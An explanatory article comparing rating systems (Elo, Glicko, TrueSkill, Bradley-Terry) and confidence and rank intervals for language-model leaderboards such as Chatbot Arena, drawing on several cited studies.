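Scores on Arena also change when the model and the voters stay the same, because Arena recalculates the whole list after changing its methods. In January 2026 it applied its filters for bad votes more consistently across all past data. The ranking hardly changed, but Arena warned of larger swings for models with few votes. A chart of a model's published scores therefore mixes changes in the model, the voters and the calculation. To separate them, a researcher has to recalculate the scores from all the votes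 with one method, but Arena publishes only a fraction of its data.

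## Experiments that compare the rating systems

Several research teams have run Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry on the same results from language models. Which system performs best depends on the measure. When every model has thousands of battles, the gaps between the systems are small, except for those caused by Elo's constant $K$.

### Preserved triples and predicted wins

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley-Terry and a Markov chain method. In the Markov chain method, an imaginary walker stands on one model, picks one of its battles at random, and goes to the winner with 80% probability or to the loser with 20%. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it.

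The experiments used two datasets. One held 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model. The other came from SLAM, a tool for comparing models on specialized tasks, and held 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 battles per model.

One measure checks a ranking against the results of direct battles. If model A won most of its battles with B, and B won most of its battles with C, the three models form a triple. The ranking preserves the triple if it lists them in the order A, B, C. A random ranking would preserve about one triple in six.

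The other measure, an F1 score, checks forecasts. Daynauth and colleagues fitted ratings to 75% of the battles and predicted how many of the remaining battles each model would win against each opponent. If $E$ is the predicted number of wins, $A$ is the actual number, and the overlap between them is the smaller of the two, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\min(E, A)}{E + A}$$

A forecast of 50 wins for a model that won 60 scores 0.91. The published figure is an average over all pairs.

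| System | Triples preserved, Arena | Triples preserved, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.29% | 56.67% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.24% | 52.50% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.54% | 53.33% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.38% | 51.67% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The four systems nearly tie on SLAM. Their percentages for triples are consistent with a total of 120 triples, which would mean the best and worst systems differ by only six triples. All four rankings were also close to a plain ranking by win rate, because every SLAM model played about the same number of battles.

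On the Arena data, the systems differ and the two measures give conflicting results. The triples measure weights a pair of models that met a few times the same as a pair that met thousands of times, so some of its majorities are probably due to chance. It also checks each ranking against the votes that produced it, so it doesn't test how well the ranking predicts new votes.

The F1 score tests predictions on new votes, but even a perfect forecaster would score below 1 because results vary by chance. The held-out Arena data average 38 battles per pair of models. If two equally strong models meet 38 times, forecasting the expected 19 wins scores about 0.94 on average. With ten battles, the average falls to 0.87. Elo's 0.90 may therefore be near the best possible score, while Bradley-Terry's 0.82 looks too low to be explained by chance alone.

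### The "rare events" explanation

Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower F1 to the "rare events" problem in logistic regression, which is used to fit Bradley-Terry. When one outcome is rare and there are few data, the fit underestimates that outcome's probability. Their example is gpt-4-turbo, which won 12,288 battles and lost 3,979. Its F1 was 0.82 under Bradley-Terry, 0.95 under Elo and 0.96 under Glicko. They also use the term for new models that win most of a small number of battles.

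Neither case fits the Arena data. Losses are not rare, since there are almost 4,000, and the exaggeration is inversely proportional to the number of battles. For gpt-4-turbo it is about 0.02 rating points. Even a model that won 90% of only 954 battles would be overrated by about one point. Daynauth and colleagues also tried a weighted fit as a remedy, and it made almost no difference.

Elo uses the same logistic curve, so the curve cannot explain the difference in F1. The two systems also ranked the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how far apart the ratings are, because wider rating gaps produce more lopsided forecasts.

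Ties could create such a difference. As the paper defines the systems, Elo and Glicko count a tie as half a win, while the Bradley-Terry fit uses only wins. If a third of gpt-4-turbo's battles were ties, it would have won about 50 battles in 100 and lost 16. A fit to the decisive votes would then predict about 75 wins in 100, which gives an F1 of 0.80 if the held-out battles include ties, close to the published 0.82. Counting ties as half wins lowers the forecast to 67 wins and raises the F1 to 0.86, which explains only part of the gap to Elo's 0.95. A small $K$ might explain more of it, because it can keep Elo's ratings too close together.

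### Glicko on large, uneven data

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets in which some models have far more battles than others. The Arena data are of this kind, but Glicko came second on F1 and third on triples. The recommendation therefore rests on the arguments that Glicko's results changed little when they varied its settings and that its RD keeps models with few battles from being overrated.

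The stability test covered 100 values of each system's main setting. Elo's F1 varied the most with $K$, and the best $K$ was below the usual 32. Glicko's F1 hardly changed with the starting rating deviation (RD). But a starting RD of 350 carries about as much weight as one battle, and every model in both datasets had at least 500 battles, so almost any reasonable value would have given the same ratings. The paper gives a similar explanation. Bradley-Terry has no such setting, so stability is a reason to prefer Glicko to Elo but not to Bradley-Terry.

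The argument about models with few battles is sound in principle, but the experiment did not test it. The Arena model with the fewest battles had 954, and with that many, Glicko's prior changes a rating by about a point at most. The triples measure also did not use the RD directly, since it depends only on the order of the ratings.

Glicko's ranking of the Arena models had a correlation of only 0.81 with Bradley-Terry's. Two systems using the same votes, with this many battles per model, should agree more closely. The order of the battles, the length of the rating periods or the treatment of ties may have caused the difference, so Glicko's low score on triples may be due more to how the team ran it than to the system itself.

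### Forecasting the next battle

A random split of the votes uses later battles to predict earlier ones. A stricter test goes through the battles in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings before using it to update them.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested how often rating systems correctly forecast Arena votes, using 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 search models and 30,000 among 17 vision models. Each forecast was a win for either side or a draw. On the search votes, Glicko-2 was right 46.95% of the time, TrueSkill 46.86%, an online version of Bradley-Terry 46.28% and Elo 43.94%. On the vision votes, Elo was right 42.8% of the time and the other three 46.9% to 47.2%.

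The gap of two to four percentage points between Elo and online Bradley-Terry is odd because the two methods are almost the same. Apart from scale, they differ in the size of the update constant ($K$ in Elo) and in how they treat draws. Online Bradley-Terry counts a draw as a win plus a loss, which doubles the size of the update. The gap probably reflects the choice of constant, but the paper does not report Elo's $K$.

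All four systems also did better when they ignored draws during updates, even though they still had to predict draws in the test. Accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% on average for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference. The paper concludes that a draw is more informative about the prompt than about the models, since draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts.

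Accuracy records only which outcome a system rated most likely, so it treats a forecast of 55% the same as one of 90%. Log-loss accounts for the difference by scoring each forecast as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A forecast that a model has a 60% chance of winning scores 0.51 if the model wins and 0.92 if it loses, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.693. Log-loss therefore penalizes an overconfident system heavily when its forecasts are wrong.

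*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports the log-loss on 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models and on records of human games. These games include Renju, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row.

| Data | Battles per competitor | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 |
| Online chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 |
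| Online Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 |

On Chatbot Arena, the losses of the best and worst of the three systems differ by 0.0009. The gaps are 9 to 15 times as large on the human games in the table, where each competitor played far fewer matches. TrueSkill has the lowest loss on chess, Go and Renju but the highest on StarCraft.

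Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into the loss of the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight, and the extra loss from learning the ratings as battles come in, called regret. For Elo with a suitably decreasing step, they prove that average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, where $N$ is the number of competitors and $T$ the number of battles. This square root is 0.009 for the Arena data and 0.23 for StarCraft. The Arena data has enough battles per model for all three systems to learn nearly the same ratings.

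More flexible systems did not help on Arena either, even though the same paper found that the Arena votes do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly (p = 0.001). A system that gives each model several numbers instead of one had a loss of 0.6611, and one that tracks a separate win rate for each pair of models had a loss of 0.6619.

Small differences in log-loss can matter at the top of a leaderboard, where models are only a few points apart. An 11-point error in the rating gap between two evenly matched models raises expected log-loss by only 0.0005, which is Glicko's margin over Elo on the Arena data.

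Tang and colleagues chose each system's settings by its loss on the data they then reported, which makes all the systems look better than they would on new data. Their TrueSkill update, as written, leaves both means unchanged after a draw, so it lacks the draw margin. They use a batch Bradley-Terry fit only as a hindsight baseline, so the results do not show how a leaderboard that refits every day would have performed.

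### Twenty reasoning models on the same questions

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* decided matches by whether the models' answers were correct, instead of by votes. Twenty models answered the 30 questions in each of four olympiad-style math benchmarks, 80 times per question. For each question and attempt, every pair of models played a match. A model won if it was right and its opponent was wrong, and the match was a tie if both were right or both were wrong. This produced 456,000 matches per benchmark.

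The paper ran 72 versions of ranking methods on these results. For Elo and Glicko, it tried counting all ties as draws, skipping all ties, and counting only the ties in which both models were right. TrueSkill and the plain Bradley-Terry fit ignored ties. The reference ranking ordered models by their average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

Most methods came close to the reference ranking. The average Kendall correlation with the reference was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark. Davidson's model matched the reference exactly on all four benchmarks and on the four combined. Glicko, with ties counted as draws, matched it on four of these five. TrueSkill and plain Bradley-Terry matched it only on the hardest benchmark.

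This result is weak evidence about which system is better, because the setup favors methods that count ties. Every pair of models met equally often, so totals that count a tie as half a win and Davidson's model both rank the models by accuracy, while a method that drops ties estimates a different quantity.

The paper proves this with an example of three models and eight questions. Model A solves six questions, B five and C two. A beats B three times and loses twice, and it beats C six times and loses twice. B beats C three times and has no losses. A Bradley-Terry fit that leaves out ties puts B about five points ahead of A, mainly because B never loses to C. Repeating the eight questions any number of times leaves this order unchanged, so more data would not make the ranking by rating match the ranking by questions solved.

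The paper also tested how stable each method's ranking is when data are scarce, by comparing its ranking from one attempt per question with its ranking from all 80. On the combined benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.865 for accuracy and 0.807 for the Elo version that counts only some ties as draws. A conservative method did better, at 0.883. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then ranks models by a low estimate of their ability, the 5th percentile of its probability distribution. This gives some support for conservative scores, but all the models had answered the same number of questions, so the test does not show how a new model with few results would rank under such a score.

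### Elo's constant step

Elo's results vary more between studies than those of any other system, mostly because of $K$. In 2023, Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging Elo ratings over at least 100 shuffles of the battles to reduce the effect of their order. They left ties to later work.

Daynauth and colleagues dispute that remedy. They ran Elo on the SLAM data with $K = 25$, averaged the ratings over 10,000 shuffles, and repeated the procedure. They found that the two runs ranked some models differently, and concluded that Elo is unsuitable for ranking language models.

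The swap is weaker evidence than it seems. With $K = 25$, a single Elo rating fluctuates by about 47 points, so an average over 10,000 shuffles fluctuates by about half a point. Two models can realistically change places only if their average ratings are within a point or two of each other. Each SLAM model had about 520 battles, which leaves a standard error of 15 points. That is too few votes to rank two such models reliably under any system, including Bradley-Terry, even though it would always put them in the same order.

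A constant $K$ distorts ratings more when the results arrive in a meaningful order. The test-time scaling paper used a $K$ of 0.05, far below the values common in chess, but half of a model's rating still comes from roughly its last 9,600 matches, about 5% of its matches on the combined benchmarks. If the matches ran question by question, roughly the last six of the 120 questions would determine half of the rating. This may be why Elo with ties as draws agreed poorly with the other methods on the combined benchmarks. Its average correlation with them was 0.855, compared with 0.962 for Glicko with the same treatment of ties. The paper notes that Elo depends on the order of the matches but does not test the effect by shuffling them.

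Glicko avoids this because its step shrinks as the RD does. If the RD never grows, Glicko weights early and late results about equally, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. Elo can do the same if its step also shrinks over time. Tang and colleagues used such a step, and their Elo came within 0.0005 of Glicko on the Arena votes. Much of Glicko's measured advantage over Elo therefore seems to come from the shrinking step, which a leaderboard can use without publishing any measure of uncertainty.

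### Forecasts and intervals for new models

None of these experiments tests how well the RD helps to rate models with few battles, which is its purpose. Those models have little effect on an average over a large log. In the data that Tang and colleagues used, the first 100 battles of all 129 models make up less than 1% of the total. Cutting the log-loss on those battles by 0.01, a big improvement, would lower the overall average by less than 0.0001.

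A better test would compute log-loss separately for battles that include a new model. The error in a new model's rating adds about 0.024 to the expected loss after 20 battles against well-measured opponents of similar strength, but only about 0.0005 after 1,000, so differences between the systems should be much easier to see early on. The test should also tune each system on earlier months and score it on later ones. It should include the batch Bradley-Terry fit, refitted each day on the votes collected up to then.

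Rating systems that predict results better usually also put more pairs in the right order, as they did in simulations by Tang and colleagues. But log-loss covers only the pairs that meet, so a system can predict those results well and still rank players wrongly. Their paper gives an example with five players. The second is at least as strong as the third against every opponent and beats the third in 60% of their games, but the schedule never pairs them. The second player wins 70% of its games against the fourth, the third wins 99% against the fifth, and the fourth and fifth are almost equal. A Bradley-Terry fit predicts every scheduled pair perfectly but places the third player about 640 points ahead of the second. After 10,000 simulated games, the two players' confidence intervals are far apart and in the wrong order. Some of the test battles should therefore pair models at random, as Arena's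 near-uniform sampling mostly does.

Log-loss also does not check the published uncertainty directly. A researcher can do that by measuring coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The researcher would record each new model's 95% interval after 50, 100 and 500 votes, then compare it with a rating computed from thousands of later votes. About 95% of the intervals should contain the later rating, with some allowance for the error in that rating. With 129 models, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test could detect intervals with only 85% coverage but not those with 93%.

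Measuring coverage would show whether intervals contain the true rating too often or too rarely. If a third of battles are ties, the usual formulas make intervals too wide, so 95% intervals would contain the true rating about 98% of the time. When Glicko rates a strong newcomer in a single batch, the interval can be narrow but centred about 100 points too low, so it can exclude the true rating. A test of the ranking alone might not detect this error, because the newcomer would still rank well above the opponents it beat.

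## Confidence intervals for scores and for ranks

Arena calculates the uncertainty in its ratings after the Bradley-Terry fit. It did this by resampling votes until July 2025 and has used a formula since. It also uses the intervals around the ratings to give each model a range of possible ranks, which is easy to misread.

### Resampling the votes

The older method is the bootstrap. Arena drew battles at random from its record until it had a new dataset of the same size. A battle could be drawn more than once, so each new dataset repeated some battles and left out more than a third of the original ones. Arena fitted ratings to many such datasets and used the spread of each model's ratings as its uncertainty. A typical 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of those ratings.

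In the earlier example of 1,200 battles, counting ties as half wins gave A a lead of 23 points over B. Across resampled datasets, the lead would have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, so its confidence interval would run from about 7 to 39 points.

The bootstrap accounts for ties and for uncertainty in opponents' scores, which the simple standard error formula, $347/\sqrt{n}$, leaves out. But it requires repeatedly refitting the whole leaderboard to millions of battles.

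### The closed-form interval

On 23 July 2025 Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators. An M-estimator is an estimate that maximizes or minimizes a sum with one term per observation, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. With many independent battles, the errors in such estimates follow a normal distribution, and the theorem gives its variances:

$$V = H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}$$

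$$H = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_b w_b\, p_b(1-p_b)\, x_b x_b^\top, \qquad G = \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_b w_b^2\, (y_b-p_b)^2\, x_b x_b^\top$$

Here $w_b$ is the weight of battle $b$, and $x_b$ is a column of numbers with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. As before, $p_b$ is the predicted chance that the first model wins, $y_b$ is the result, and $s$ is 173.7. One rating must stay fixed as a reference point.

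$H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which the simple standard error also uses. $G$ measures how far the actual results lie from the predictions. Statisticians call $V$ the sandwich variance because $G$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. For one model whose opponents have well-known ratings, it reduces to

$$SE = \frac{s\,\sqrt{\sum_b w_b^2\,(y_b - p_b)^2}}{\sum_b w_b\, p_b(1-p_b)}$$

If all weights are 1 and every battle ends in a win or a loss as the model predicts, this reduces to the simple formula. Ties between equal models add nothing to the sum in the numerator, so the formula corrects for them without a special rule.

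The sandwich variance also remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, which is why Chiang and colleagues recommended it. In that case, the interval covers the rating that the same fit would reach with unlimited votes of the same kind, though that rating may not be a good summary of the AI model.

Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals in a simulation and chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. LMArena still kept the bootstrap on its public leaderboard for more than a year. When it switched, it found that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. LMArena reports that its new code runs more than 30 times as fast, partly because it no longer resamples. The new code prints a variance for each model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the variance was 10.85, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval of ±6.5 points.

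### Why reweighting widens the intervals

Arena announced a new weighting scheme on the same day, to be fair to new models with few votes and to retired models that can't collect more. Like Chiang and colleagues' weights, it gives rare pairings more weight. Each battle's weight is inversely proportional to how often battles of its kind appear.

Suppose a model has fought 900 battles against opponent X and 100 against opponent Y, and all three are about equally strong. If each battle is weighted by one over the number of times the pair has met, the 100 battles against Y count as much in total as the 900 against X. These uneven weights raise the numerator of the formula above relative to its denominator, which increases the standard error from 11.0 to 18.3 points. The 1,000 battles then give the same precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

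The weighted fit has a wider interval, but it also estimates a different rating. Suppose X and Y have the same rating, and a model beats X 60% of the time and Y 50% of the time. If the model faced X more often, the unweighted fit could put it 63 points above them, while the weighted fit gives 35 points because it counts X and Y equally. A leaderboard that paired models evenly from the start would also give 35 points, without the loss of precision.

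Arena warned that the wider intervals would produce more ties in the ranking, especially on leaderboards with few votes, such as the one for image understanding.

### Comparison with a rating deviation

Unlike both of these methods, Glicko's RD ignores the results. After 1,000 even battles against well-measured opponents, the figures compare as follows:

| 1,000 even battles | Bootstrap or closed form | Glicko's RD |
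|---|---|---|
| All decisive, equal weights | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One third tied | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 900 against X and 100 against Y, reweighted | 18.3 | 11.0 |

The RD is the safer measure of uncertainty when a model has very few battles. If a newcomer has won all three of its battles, every bootstrap resample also contains only wins, so the bootstrap doesn't account for possible losses. Glicko's prior still leaves the newcomer with an RD of 174. The closed form also fails here, because its normal approximation needs many battles. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes avoids the problem.

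A confidence interval refers to repeated samples of votes, whereas an RD describes a belief about one model, given a prior and the results so far. With a thousand votes and no ties, the two agree numerically. At any number of votes, though, an RD covers only one model at a time, but the closed form gives a full table of covariances, which measure how the errors in any two ratings move together. Testing whether one model is better than another requires those covariances.

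### The rank spread

Most readers look at a model's rank before its rating. Chiang and colleagues defined a model's approximate rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. By November 2025, LMArena had replaced these shared ranks with a raw rank, which is the model's place by rating with no ties, and a rank spread, which is the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

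Arena defines the two ends by counting other models:

$$\text{best} = 1 + \#\{\text{models whose lower end is above this model's upper end}\}$$

$$\text{worst} = 1 + \#\{\text{models whose upper end is above this model's lower end}\}$$

A model's best rank assumes that its true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculated ratings and spreads for 45 models from a public set of Arena votes from 2025. These are their first eight:

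| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,126 | 1,120–1,133 | 1–1 |
| o3 | 1,083 | 1,076–1,089 | 2–7 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1,081 | 1,074–1,088 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (May) | 1,078 | 1,068–1,088 | 2–8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1,077 | 1,069–1,084 | 2–8 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1,074 | 1,066–1,082 | 2–8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,070 | 1,062–1,077 | 2–8 |
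| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,064 | 1,058–1,070 | 4–8 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval entirely above that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so o3's best rank is 2. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have an upper end above 1,076, the lower end of o3's interval, so o3's worst rank is 7. Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval runs from 1,058 to 1,070. Three models have intervals entirely above it, and seven, including those three, have an upper end above 1,058, so its rank is between 4 and 8.

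### Overlapping spreads

Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied, because both could be fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh. But their rating intervals are more than six points apart. If the two errors are independent, o3's 19-point lead is 4.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 37,000 tries.

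The rank spreads of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap because each allows for different arrangements of the models. For o3 to be seventh, its rating has to be near the bottom of its interval while five models in the pack are near the top of theirs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash to be fourth, its rating has to be near the top of its interval while four of those five models are near the bottom of theirs. These can't both happen, and o3 is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash in every arrangement the rating intervals allow.

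The ninth model in the same data, a version of Qwen3 235B with reasoning off, is a more extreme case. Its rating interval overlaps those of only two models below it, but its rank spread of 9–11 overlaps those of ten, down to MiniMax-M1, which is 19th and 28 points behind. Under Arena's rule, a reader would treat all ten as equal to it.

A rank spread fairly describes where one model may stand, but it is unsuitable for comparing two models. Rating intervals are better for that, although they can also mislead.

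### Overlapping intervals

If two rating intervals do not overlap, the models almost certainly differ. The reverse does not hold. Two 95% intervals just touch when the gap between the ratings is 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. A test at the 5% level needs a smaller gap:

$$|R_A - R_B| > 1.96\,\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between two scores is smaller than the sum of their standard errors because the two errors rarely reach their extremes together in opposite directions. When the standard errors are equal, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only at a lead of 2.77 standard errors of the difference, so a reader who requires a gap between the intervals is in effect testing at the 0.6% level.

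Grok 3 preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash fall between the two thresholds. Their intervals overlap by about three points, but the 10-point lead is 2.1 standard errors of the difference, which is significant at the 5% level.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. The general version subtracts twice their covariance inside the square root. The covariance can matter when a leaderboard fixes one model's rating as a reference, as Chatbot Arena did by setting Mixtral 8x7B to 1,114. If the votes make the reference model look 5 points too weak, every other rating is 5 points too high. This shared error widens the other models' intervals but cancels in the difference between any two of them.

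### Testing many pairs at once

A 5% test will wrongly show a difference between two equally strong models one time in twenty. With 45 models there are 990 pairs, so if all the models were equally strong, about 50 pairs would look different by chance. A ranking depends on all of these comparisons together, so each one needs a stricter test.

Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by building one region that contains all the true ratings at once with 95% probability. The guarantee is strong, but for 45 models the region they describe extends about 7.8 standard errors on either side of each rating, four times as far as an ordinary interval. On the data above, Gemini 2.5 Pro would share first place with o3 despite leading it by 9 standard errors.

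*Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) bounds the rank of a single model. It gives that model an ordinary 95% interval and every other model a slightly more conservative one, then counts the models whose intervals lie entirely above or entirely below that model's interval. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses this method to rank the techniques it compares. Arena counts in the same way but uses ordinary 95% intervals for all models, so its rank spread has no stated probability of containing the true rank.

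Neuhof and Benjamini test the differences directly instead of using intervals, and apply Sture Holm's correction for multiple tests. To find a model's best possible rank, they test whether each of the other 44 models is better than it. Holm's procedure sorts the results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must be significant at 2.5% divided by 44, the next at 2.5% divided by 43, and so on, until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false positive within 2.5%, however the tests depend on one another. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models found to be better. Testing whether each of the other models is worse gives the worst possible rank in the same way.

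For example, the procedure finds ten models clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is 20th by rating. The next strongest case is GPT-4.1, which leads Gemma by 3.0 standard errors, but the procedure requires 3.2 at that step. It therefore stops, and Gemma's best rank is 11. Arena's rule gives 14 because it also counts GPT-4.1 and two other models, whose intervals lie above Gemma's by about a point or less.

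Twenty-three of the 45 Holm intervals match Arena's rank spreads, including those of the first ten models. Another 21 are wider, mostly by one or two ranks at either end. Only the interval for the last-placed model, Magistral Medium, is narrower, at 44–45 compared with a spread of 43–45. Its score interval overlaps that of the 43rd model, which it trails by 2.4 standard errors. Holm's procedure has only two tests left at that point, so this gap is enough to separate the two models.

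Arena's spread is a reasonable approximation here, though slightly too narrow in the middle of the table. Neuhof and Benjamini guarantee 95% coverage for each model separately, but not for all 45 intervals at once.

### Bootstrapping the ranks

A simpler way to get a rank interval is to bootstrap it, which means resampling the results, ranking the models in each resample, and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this on simulated data with 10 or 30 models. When no models had tied true scores, the bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time. When some did, coverage fell to 66%. The Holm intervals reached 98% coverage with ties and 99.9% without.

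Part of the drop comes from a strict definition of a correct interval. If five models are tied for third, their true ranks run from 3 to 7, and an interval counts as correct only if it contains all five ranks. The bootstrap does poorly by this definition because each resample resembles the original data. A model that did well in the original sample by luck also does well in most resamples and almost never ranks last among its equals, so its interval leaves out the lower ranks.

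The 66% figure is a concern for sites that bootstrap the ranks themselves, because the models at the top of a leaderboard tend to be nearly equal. It does not describe Arena's old leaderboard, which bootstrapped the ratings and then compared their intervals.

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a tournament between coding agents. In each turn, one agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other agent reviews the change and wins the turn if its version passes all the tests, including hidden ones for the bug. Eleven participants, each a language model combined with the software that runs it as an agent, played 50 matches of 30 turns.

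Minn and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 50 match results and resampled the matches 1,000 times. No two adjacent participants in the ranking differ at the 95% level. GPT-5.5 running in Codex came first, about 63 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 running in mini-swe-agent, but its rank interval is 1–5 and the runner-up's is 1–6. The tournament does separate groups, since the first six participants all have rank intervals within 1–7 and the last three within 8–11.

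The uncertainty is so large because each 30-turn match counts in the fit as a single win, loss or draw, and each participant played at most ten matches. Confirming a 63-point lead would take about 240 matches per participant against evenly matched opponents.

Short records also distort the bootstrap. The leader had eight wins, one draw and one loss. About 13% of resamples contain neither the draw nor the loss, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives no finite rating to a competitor that wins every game. On the 400-point scale, the leader's published interval runs from 226 to 1,647 points above the average participant. The upper end falls among the resamples in which the leader wins every game, so it probably reflects how the fitting software handles those cases.

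Claude Opus 4.8 appears twice, once with mini-swe-agent and once with Claude Code. The two rating intervals overlap slightly, but the rank intervals, 1–6 and 7–9, do not, which is the reverse of the pattern for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranks here come from whole resamples, so each resample compares the two entries under the same set of matches.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimate the effect of each vote from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood. For a model with well-measured opponents, removing battle $b$ changes its rating by about

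$$-\frac{s\,(y_b - p_b)}{\sum_b p_b(1-p_b)}$$

For a model with 1,000 even battles, removing a loss to an equal opponent raises its rating by 0.35 points. Removing a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time raises the rating by 0.66 points, so the search picks out upsets.

The procedure starts with a model inside the top group and its closest rival outside it. It ranks all votes by their estimated effect on the gap between the two, removes the most influential, and refits the ratings exactly. If the order hasn't changed, it moves on to the next closest pair. The exact refit confirms every reported change, but the search can miss others. On about 50,000 votes, it takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

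Huang and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. They repeated the search for such votes on a ranking based on bootstrap intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, added a model to those sharing first place. Removing 25 of 24,469 votes changed the top group on Arena's search leaderboard, and removing 160 of 10,501 changed it on the web development leaderboard.

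These results do not mean the intervals were wrong, because a confidence interval describes how much a rating would vary if the votes were a different random sample, and the 29 votes were the most damaging the search could find. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the first model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. Removing a random 1% never changed the leader on any other leaderboard they tested.

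Some fragility of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a model has $n$ battles against equally strong opponents. Removing one of its losses raises its rating by about $347/n$ points, and its standard error is $347/\sqrt{n}$, so removing $\sqrt{n}$ losses raises the rating by one standard error. That is 100 votes, or 1%, for a model with 10,000 battles, and 1,000 votes, or 0.1%, for a model with a million. With a million battles, removing the right 0.3% of votes would erase a lead of three standard errors, which almost everyone would accept as real.

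The 29 votes are a small shift when measured in standard errors. They would move the score of a model with 5,000 battles by 0.4 to 0.8 standard errors, depending on how many were upsets. A list of dozens of models usually has one whose interval ends that close to the leader's.

MT-Bench was far more robust. It took 92 of 3,355 human votes to change its leader, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions may be the reason. But MT-Bench has only six models, and the size of the lead may explain most of the contrast, since 92 votes correspond to a lead of roughly two standard errors, while the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. The method is probably most useful for finding influential votes so that someone can read them. If careless or hostile voters cast many of those votes, confidence intervals won't reveal the problem.

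### What the intervals assume

The bootstrap and the closed form both treat battles as independent. Arena's video leaderboards violated this assumption until March 2026, because several people could vote on the same two videos. If ten people voted on each pair of videos and always agreed, 1,000 votes would contain only 100 independent results. The true standard error would be 35 points, but the usual formula would give 11.

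A cluster-robust version of the sandwich variance handles this by adding up the differences $y_b - p_b$ within each group of related votes before squaring them, so votes that agree count as one large deviation instead of many small ones. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses this method and treats all comparisons between the same two competitors as one group. The method requires knowing which votes are related, which is harder when they are related because the same person cast them.

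The intervals also account only for errors that shrink with more votes. When Arena began counting battles that start from a direct chat, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from the same company's models. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. Without those terms, more votes would have narrowed the intervals around ratings that were slightly wrong. The sandwich variance does not correct this bias, because it only guarantees that the interval covers whatever the fit converges to.

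That value also depends on who votes, what they ask and how the models were set up at the time. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rated language models at successive stages of training by having a fixed AI judge compare stories the models wrote. They describe their bootstrap intervals as conditional, since resampling the matches can't show how the results would change with a different judge or newly written stories. Arena's intervals are likewise conditional on its mix of prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini offer a separate, usually wider interval for a model's rank on a new kind of task.

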